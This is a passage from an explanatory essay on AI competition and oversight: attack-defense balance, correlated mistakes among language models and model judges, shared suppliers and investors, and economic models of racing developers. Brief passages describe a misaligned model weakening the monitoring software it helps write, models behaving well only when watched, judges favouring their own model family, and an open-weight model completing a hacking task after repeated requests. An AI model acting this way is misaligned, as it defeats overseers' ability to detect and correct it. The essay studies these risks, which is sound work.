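Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless governments become much better at stopping dangerous individuals and at cooperating with one another. Bostrom does not claim to know that it is true. The remedies could include constant surveillance of everyone, which Bostrom accepts could also help a tyrant. That would be a serious drawback for anyone who worries about losing checks on power.

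This argument applies to open-weight models because, as AISI points out, their developers permanently lose the ability to improve safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few more attempts. A long simulated attack with that model cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for the closed Claude models in the same test.

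Defenders may also be slower than attackers to use new tools. In reply to Delangue, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

Even Buterin doubts that defense will always keep up. In a 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested building controls into large AI computers so that international bodies could cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. These controls would be less effective once capable models could run on ordinary computers.

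### Whether attack or defense gains more

Much of the disagreement is about whether better technology helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer varies by field. Software is one of the more hopeful cases. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that better tools for finding flaws may help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides search for them independently with the same tools. If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, attackers have 9 that the defenders missed. If each finds half, attackers have 25. But if each finds 99 percent, attackers have only about 1, because the defenders have missed only 1 flaw in total.

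That good outcome depends on defenders fixing flaws before attackers use them. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that organizations could eventually use AI to find and repair flaws in the software they run, without waiting for its makers. Until then, old hospital equipment and abandoned programs may stay open to attack for years. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 effects of AI on cyber conflict and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer on whether AI favors attackers or defenders.

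Biology looks worse for defenders. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but testing and approval took until December. AI could shorten design further, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine, while a virus spreads on its own. Air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light would work against many airborne diseases even before anyone identified them, but someone has to install them in millions of buildings.

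For software, giving the organizations that maintain widely used code a short head start and then opening access broadly is easier to defend than restricting access permanently. The same policy could be reckless for a model that makes it much easier to design a pathogen. But a general-purpose model may be good at both securing software and designing pathogens. Unless its developer can reliably remove the dangerous biological knowledge, publishing the weights to help software defenders also gives that knowledge to everyone else.

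## Are organizations independent if they share models, suppliers and investors?

Organizations that compete can still fail together if they depend on the same models, suppliers or owners. Language models from different developers often give the same wrong answer, and in one experiment a panel of nine models provided only about as much independent evidence as two independent models would. Rival developers also rent computers from the same few cloud companies, two of which own more than a quarter of Anthropic. Sharing also has advantages, because one repair to a common tool can protect everyone who uses it.

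### A better tool can leave both its users worse off

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single variety of a crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a disaster.

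In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the best candidate left on its list.

Suppose three candidates are worth 12, 6 and 0 to either of two firms. Each firm's recruiters rank the candidates correctly half the time and randomly otherwise. A shared algorithm ranks them correctly 53 percent of the time and randomly otherwise. The firms' two hires are worth an average total of 15.25 if both firms use recruiters and 15.18 if both use the algorithm. Each firm still does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it and end up worse off than if both had used recruiters.

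The loss comes from the firm that hires second. With the shared ranking, it can only take the algorithm's second choice. Its own recruiters would have judged the candidates independently, and would often have picked the best candidate when the first firm overlooked them. The loss in this example is only half a percent, and it disappears once the algorithm's figure rises above about 54 percent.

If two auditors of an AI system use the same model to decide which transcripts to read, the second will mostly read what the first has already read. Firms competing for staff have a similar problem, although auditors don't compete for faults.

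### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from several developers would solve this problem if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

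Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this similarity may come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both give the right answer will be counted as making the same mistake when the key is wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had ranked them at random. Part of the difference is legitimate, because every employer should turn down an unsuitable applicant. But if one model underrates an applicant, the next employer's model may underrate them too.

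Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted shared errors into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. By the same measure, ten people were worth between four and six votes.

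Many of these questions were ambiguous, which makes shared errors more likely, but the panel had only 2.7 effective votes even on the questions where people mostly agreed. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations had about 2.6 effective votes in a test on product data, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. In Kohli's tests, however, the best individual judge did about as well as the panel or better.

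Choosing models from different families, meaning different developers' product lines, helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows why. Two models both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are how often each accepts false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If both models accept 25 percent of false claims and *ρ* is 0.36, they accept the same false claim 13 percent of the time. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces that to 11 percent. Halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 5.5 percent.

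Those two values of *ρ* come from an experiment with 15 open-weight models, in which the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the verdicts, pairing across families slightly raised that rate. An auditor choosing a second model should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to who made it.

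Researchers disagree about whether better models fail in more similar ways. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that their mistakes became more alike as ability rose. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) suggests the opposite for programming. On its scale, where 0 means independent failures, the most similar pair of weak models scored 2.4. The least similar pair, which were stronger models, scored 0.8, so they still failed together more often than chance would predict.

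Some combinations of models make fewer errors than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models from 20 providers construct their answers to everyday requests. They then formed groups of five models that differed as much as possible from one another and had each group vote on exam questions. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. The gain is modest partly because the 38 models were so alike.

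### Judges that favor similar models

Developers and researchers often have one model grade another's work, because human grading is slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues tested whether the grader prefers models that resemble it. They had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model by giving both a multiple-choice version of the questions and comparing their mistakes.

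A judge model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models. But on the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was right 51 percent of the time and the Qwen model 41 percent. Across all the judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was 0.84. Part of this is because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. These results don't establish that similarity caused the higher scores.

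In tests, many newer models also favor their own answers or those of their model family when acting as judges, but not all do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked one another's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers almost three positions higher than the other judges did, and Claude Opus 5 placed its own about one position higher. *UXBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored their own families, while Claude Opus 4.7 rated Claude models too low. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent preference in either of its two judges.

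A biased AI judge may still rank models correctly. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 gave Claude agents an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, but its ranking of the agents closely matched GPT-5.5's. The extra points matter more in a safety test with a pass mark, where a lenient score can pass a model that would otherwise fail.

### Checkers that use the developer's models

Wijk and colleagues used one of OpenAI's own models to analyze the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Regulators and corporate customers may have to do the same as agents produce more records than people can read. If they all use one developer's model to examine that developer's systems, they could miss the same problems those systems miss.

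A developer's own safeguards can also depend on the AI they are meant to check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns about AI systems that help write the monitoring and logging software for later AI systems. A misaligned model could then weaken the tools people rely on to catch it.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) suggests asking any company that claims independent review to show that the reviewing model comes from a different family. An outsider could verify that, but it is a weak test, because the most similar pair among Kohli's nine judges, Claude and Gemini, came from different developers. A stronger test would be to plant known faults in the records and count how many the reviewing model misses.

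Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. The method can't detect cases where both models accept only the false claim, because those answers are consistent.

Most of this research uses exam questions, ratings and short claims. It doesn't measure how often a model overlooks sabotage by another copy of itself, so the risk in a real investigation could be smaller or larger.

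### When one supplier fails

Developers that build different models can still need the same chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC also makes the chips that Google and Amazon designed themselves, so a developer that switches from Nvidia to those chips still depends on TSMC's factories. Three large failures in computing services suggest how far one supplier's fault can spread.

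| Date | Supplier | What went wrong | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 19, 2024 | CrowdStrike, a security software company | A faulty update crashed Windows computers | About 8.5 million computers; Delta alone canceled about 7,000 flights |
| October 20, 2025 | Amazon's cloud business | A software error erased the network addresses of a database service in Virginia | About 15 hours; over 17 million user reports of problems |
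| November 18, 2025 | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites | An oversized file crashed its traffic software | Almost six hours; ChatGPT, Claude and X among the services disrupted |

Amazon ran several copies of the program that updates those network addresses, so that one could take over if another failed. Two copies got out of step and helped cause the failure when one deleted the records that the other had just put in place.

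Some of the services that went down help people detect or report problems. Amazon's outage disrupted Signal, an encrypted messaging app that journalists and their sources use. Cloudflare's outage disrupted Downdetector, a site where people check whether other services are down. An evaluator that keeps its tools on the same cloud as the developer it monitors could lose them just when it needs them.

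In November 2026, Fortune reported that four major American systems had broken down within six days and that flawed software patches had disrupted banks and airlines.

These outages are good evidence that separate companies share points of failure, but they are a poor guide to how a misaligned AI system would behave. Users notice an outage within minutes, and the supplier has a strong incentive to fix it. A misaligned system may keep giving plausible answers, so the companies that use it might have no reason to look for a fault. An outage also stops harmful uses along with useful ones, while a misaligned system can keep doing damage until someone detects the problem. The danger is greatest if an outage stops organizations from checking a misaligned system but leaves the system running.

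### Cloud and chip companies as investors

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about their AI partnerships. FTC staff described the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. All three investors also develop their own AI models.

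The developers agreed to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services. To varying degrees, the investors also got a share of revenue, a right to be consulted and access to technical and financial information. According to the FTC, one cloud company described what it learned as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future needs. FTC staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers, and that investors might limit other developers' access to computing power.

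Two of the agency's commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the facts but called the section warning of possible effects speculation (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The study covered only three partnerships, and the staff said it was not a full economic analysis. The study shows that the investors could influence developers, but not that they used that influence to silence a safety concern.

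In October 2025, a restructuring gave Microsoft about 27 percent of OpenAI. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon would own 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent. Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) reports that their holdings were worth over $300 billion at the offering price. Seven chip and cloud suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, also agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's stock. Microsoft therefore has money in both OpenAI and Anthropic while selling AI products that compete with theirs.

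The cloud companies' shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Founder LLC would hold 50.1 percent of the voting power, so the cloud companies can't replace Anthropic's management. But they have other kinds of leverage. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, and that cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

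A cloud company is one of the few outsiders that could shut down a dangerous AI system, but a large investment in the developer makes doing so more expensive. If Amazon publicly cut off Anthropic for safety reasons and Anthropic's share price fell by 10 percent, Amazon and Google would together lose about $30 billion on paper. Amazon would also put its cloud contract at risk. An investor has a strong reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the developer, and access to technical information may help it notice trouble early. But it would usually prefer to handle faults privately, which leaves customers and other developers uninformed.

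Google's investment in Anthropic also changes how the two rivals treat each other, though perhaps not by much. For every dollar of profit Google takes from Anthropic, it loses about 14 cents through its stake. It still gains a net of about 86 cents, so it has plenty of reason to compete.

### Funds that own every rival

Large investment funds spread their money across whole industries. Vanguard and BlackRock, for example, are among the biggest shareholders of Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Economists call this common ownership, and they disagree about whether it makes companies compete less.

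Suppose a fund owns 7 percent of each of two AI developers. A price cut by the first developer would earn it $60 million and cost the second $80 million. Someone who owned shares only in the first would want the price cut. The fund would lose 7 percent of the $20 million difference, or $1.4 million, so it would prefer that the first developer kept its prices unchanged.

The best-known evidence comes from airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that fares on the average American route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. They found a similar pattern using only the ownership changes that followed BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large fund manager.

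Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reexamined the airline data and reached the opposite conclusion. The first study's measure of common ownership combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of a route. They found that the link with fares came from the market shares, which can change along with fares for many reasons other than common ownership. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson also found that breakfast cereal prices fit a model of ordinary competition better than one in which companies protect their shareholders' other investments.

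It is also unclear how a fund would get managers to compete less. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) propose that it need not ask them to. They found that executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance where common ownership is greater, which would weaken their incentive to compete for customers. In AI, founders further limit the funds' influence. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of them at Alphabet.

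The main concern about shared investors is that they might make an AI developer less willing to expose a rival's fault. A scandal at one company can scare customers away from the whole industry, and a fund that owns every competitor loses on all of them. But that fund would also bear more of the losses from a serious AI accident than an investor in one company, so it has a reason to push every developer to be careful. There is no direct evidence of either effect at AI companies so far.

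### What sharing makes easier

Partnerships with cloud companies may have increased the number of frontier developers. One company told the FTC that only a few developers could afford to go beyond the best models of the time, and that such partnerships helped them keep up. Without Amazon's and Google's money, Anthropic might have been too small to compete with OpenAI or to test OpenAI's models. Having two rival cloud companies as investors makes Anthropic less dependent on either one.

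Shared tools let researchers reuse what they learn. Once Arditi and colleagues had found what controls refusals in some open-weight models, other researchers could look for the same pattern in other models, and so could attackers. Evaluators who share testing software can also run the same test in the same way and compare their results directly.

A repair to a shared system can also reach its users quickly, though it doesn't always. Amazon's engineers restored thousands of companies' services by fixing one system. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

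Some researchers think the fear of monoculture is exaggerated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that when firms are free to choose their tools, the availability of a shared tool can do only modest harm overall. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. These results concern the average quality of many decisions, such as whom to hire. They are less reassuring about rare faults in AI systems, because a single shared mistake could do more damage than many good decisions could offset.

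*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* also points out that one shared tool could combine the information from many separate tools, and so be more accurate than any of them. AI evaluators could do this by pooling their tests and giving each evaluator the full set. The pool would catch more problems than any one evaluator's tests, as long as the evaluators kept developing new tests separately. If they all stopped writing new tests and relied on the common set, a developer could train its models to pass it.

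## Would fewer developers be safer?

Most economic models of AI development imply that fewer competing developers would be safer, because each would have less reason to hurry. In a model published in November 2026, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers and 75 percent with three, but a common rule for all three lowers it to 6 percent. These models don't account for the fact that rivals can expose one another's faults, or that a lone developer could misuse its power. Both omissions matter for the most extreme proposal, merging all Western development into one project.

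### Why more teams take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's caution. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

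The result depends on how much the teams mind losing, which the model calls enmity, or *e*. At 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, so a high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the probability of disaster is

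1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, that is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Taking slightly less care raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But its carelessness does harm only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. The more teams there are, the less each one loses by being careless. Less hostile teams are safer. With *e* at 0.5, two teams take no risks at all, although five still have a 60 percent chance of disaster.

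Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. If two teams with *μ* and *e* at 1 know each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind takes less care. Adding teams lowers the risk in one case, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With *μ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

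### Racing at a loss

Caution also takes money and computing power that a developer could use to move faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models that choice for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

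They also found a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they no longer expect to gain from achieving AGI and think it will do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose AGI earns the winner $10 billion if it is safe, while a disaster costs every firm $15 billion whoever causes it. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, the winner loses an average of $2.5 billion. But a firm that stays out while a rival wins loses an average of $7.5 billion, so joining the race is the better choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and calls these conditions the "suicide region". It argues that well-designed liability could still deter a developer, even though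 no court could collect damages after human extinction. The same misalignment can cause smaller disasters that a developer would have to pay for, and the developer can't know in advance which kind will occur.

The critical market size also affects what a government should do about computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can pursue both speed and safety, but when there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The researchers also see merit in adding a public project that puts safety first. In their model, an extra developer can reduce the danger if it is cautious enough, because private firms respond by being more careful.

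### Releasing a product too early

Developers can also hurry by releasing a model before they finish testing it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied two firms that can each release a product now or test it first. Suppose a safe product earns a monopolist $1 billion in each of two periods, an unsafe one costs its maker $4.5 billion, and one product in five is unsafe. A firm that releases immediately loses an average of $100 million in the first period. Testing takes one period and finds every fault, so two firms acting together would both test first.

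Firms acting separately may not wait for testing. Suppose that if both products turn out to be safe, the firm that released first keeps 65 percent of the market instead of half. If the two products' risks are independent, both are safe 64 percent of the time, so the head start is worth an average of $96 million, slightly too little to justify going first. If the products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, both are safe 80 percent of the time. The head start is then worth $120 million, and each firm releases early whatever the other does. Similar technology therefore gives rivals more reason to release untested products, as well as making them worse at catching each other's mistakes.

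Even with independent risks, both firms may release early out of what Choi and colleagues call the fear of missing out. If one firm expects the other to release early, it can do the same and bear only half of the first-period loss, because the two firms share the market. Competition can also cause too much delay. When testing is unreliable and the products are very similar, each firm may wait for the other to release and reveal whether the technology is safe.

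### When two firms hold back

Developers that can watch and respond to each other may slow down without any agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

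If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, so the result can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety and more patience about profits both make restraint easier.

The risk of disaster may have to be quite high before competing firms agree to slow down. Suppose two equal firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year at full speed, but by 5 percent if they kept to the pace of safety research. Slowing down together is worth it to them only if racing carries a disaster rate of at least 5 percent a year. The rate may have to be even higher for them to hold back, because each firm is also tempted to pull ahead alone.

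In the middle range of risk, an AI firm prefers to hold back if its rival does. The common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, is therefore wrong for that range. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes the comparison and lets readers enter their own probabilities of catastrophe.

Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about capabilities made the race more dangerous. Teams in that model choose their level of caution only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point, because today's developers release new AI systems every few weeks and could respond to one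 another. However, it covers only two firms, and watching four rivals would be harder.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much safety a developer would have to gain before it accepted one more month of delay. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time. A catastrophe at any developer would destroy the value of all of them, and if there is none, one developer wins a large commercial prize. A racing developer accepts the month of delay only if

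*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *V* is how much the total hazard falls if every developer takes one more month, and *N* is the number of developers. The discount rate, *r*, is how much value a payoff loses with each month of delay. *κ* measures how much a head start helps, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. In Gan's main example *κ* is 0.075, so each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08.

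The formula comes from comparing what one developer gains and loses by waiting a month alone. The total hazard falls by only *V*/*N*, and although this protects all the developers, the one that waits counts only the benefit to itself. It loses *r* because its payoff comes later, and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* because it is less likely to win the prize. Multiplying both sides of this comparison by *N* gives the formula. Under a common rule, all the developers wait together, so the hazard falls by the full *V* and none of them becomes less likely to win. They therefore accept the delay if *V* is at least *r*.

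With three developers, *r* at 0.25 percent a month and *π* at 0.5, the right side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. That is 33 times the 0.25 percent that would be enough under a common rule. The table shows the results when every developer devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety research.

| Developers | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
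|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it applies to all three. A single developer would have no rivals, so the formula reduces to *V* ≥ *r*, and the developer would choose the same slow pace as the common rule.

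If all three developers raise the share of computing power they devote to safety research from 5 to 25 percent, they also race faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

These probabilities depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set *κ* so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the probability of catastrophe from racing is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent, and below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* produces the race that Gan assumed. A rule that made development take 69 months would also be hard to sustain politically. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff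 period by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

The finding that more developers means more danger is more robust than the exact figures. The main version of Gan's model assumes that if each developer does a given amount of research, the total danger is the same however many developers there are. If each developer instead adds its own fixed hazard, extra competition can make each one slow down, but total risk still rises with each added developer, from one to five.

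Gan also found that the race would disappear, without removing any developers, if every developer published its capability findings immediately. No one could get ahead, so speed would not help anyone win the prize. Each developer's research would bring its own payoff nearer only by advancing everyone, which would raise the hazard in the same proportion. Each would therefore choose the same pace as under a common rule, however many developers there were.

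Real publication is slower and less complete than in the model. A delay of a few months restores part of the head start, and developers may keep their best research private. Foreign rivals could use the findings without publishing their own. The model also covers only catastrophes caused by misalignment, so it leaves out people who would use the published findings to do harm.

### Adding rivals that catch mistakes

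No developer in these models finds a fault in a rival's system in time to prevent harm. Gan holds each developer's safety effort fixed. The safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, and firms in Choi and colleagues' model learn about a rival's product only after its release. The models therefore include the main drawback of having more developers but leave out one of the main benefits.

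We can make a rough correction by combining Gan's results with the illustrative detection rate used earlier. Suppose each rival has a 30 percent chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cause a catastrophe, and that the developer then fixes it. The table shows the probability of catastrophe if checking does not change how fast anyone works.

| Developers | No checking | Rivals check independently | Rivals share one fate half the time |
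|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 53% | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 75% | 49% | 56% |
| 4 | 81% | 44% | 58% |
| 5 | 81% | 33% | 55% |

Five developers are safer than two when checking is independent, but two are safer than any larger number when developers share blind spots. A single developer is still by far the safest in every column because it takes so much more time.

That advantage depends on the single developer knowing how dangerous its work is. If it saw no danger, it would go as fast as it could, with no rival to point out the mistake, and the probability of catastrophe would be 81 percent, the same as with four racing developers. Such a mistake is plausible, since OpenAI's staff advised in June 2026 that the test behind the Hugging Face attack did not need to stop. But the single developer would have to make it almost half the time to be as dangerous as two racing developers that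 check each other, and those two could also misjudge the danger. Even allowing for such mistakes, in the models, fewer developers still means a lower risk from misalignment. None of the models includes a developer that uses its system to take power.

### Who bears the losses

Concentration can also make developers more careful by giving each of them more to lose. When three developers share an industry, each ignores the harm its accidents would do to the other two, while a single owner of all three would consider the losses to all of them.

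Gan's model separates the harm from developers ignoring one another's losses from the harm from competing for the prize. With three developers racing, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. It would fall to 33 percent if each developer counted the full hazard of its own research but still competed for the prize, and to 12 percent if they ignored one another's losses but speed did not help them win. Competition for the prize therefore does more damage in this case. When racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, ignoring one another's losses accounts for slightly more of the harm on average. The argument for concentration therefore relies more on that effect if AI is less dangerous than Gan's main example assumes.

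However, even a single owner counts only its own losses. Suppose a catastrophe would cost three equal developers $1 trillion each and everyone else $297 trillion. Each developer would bear a third of 1 percent of the total. If they merged, the combined company would still bear only 1 percent.

Choi and colleagues found that a monopolist chooses the right time to release a product only if its liability equals the harm to society divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the benefit to consumers for each dollar of profit. If a disaster would cost $50 billion and consumers gain $4 for every dollar the firm earns, the right liability is $10 billion. The firm receives a fifth of the benefits, so it should pay for a fifth of the harm. This stops working if the right liability exceeds what the company can pay. A government may also be reluctant to punish its only AI developer, just as regulators would find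 it hard to close one of the last four large audit firms.

### Races to the top

Competition might also push developers to be safer. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organization Forethought, suggest three ways this could happen. Developers may examine their competitors' systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, or make safer products because customers want them. Customer demand works only if customers can tell which product is safer. They can often notice false answers, but they are unlikely to notice that a model behaves well only when someone is watching.

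Some recent events fit this idea. After customers and employees protested OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, the company added wording on surveillance. Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins after OpenAI disclosed one, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators permanent access. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for slowing AI development, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support.

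These cases are weak evidence that competition makes AI safer, because most are promises that a developer might also make to discourage regulation. Bueno de Mesquita also told the Harris School that firms may support industry-wide rules simply because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Some evidence suggests that competition lowered standards in credit ratings and car inspections where customers preferred leniency. AI customers could push standards in either direction. A bank may want a model that resists hackers, but the Pentagon wanted one with fewer restrictions.

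### The case for a single project

If three developers are safer than five, one might be safer still. The best argument for a single project is that it could pause when a pause is most needed. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes the reasoning without endorsing it. Once a leading developer's models reach a critical level, its safety team may need time to test them and add safeguards. If less careful rivals are close behind, the developer will lose the race by taking that time.

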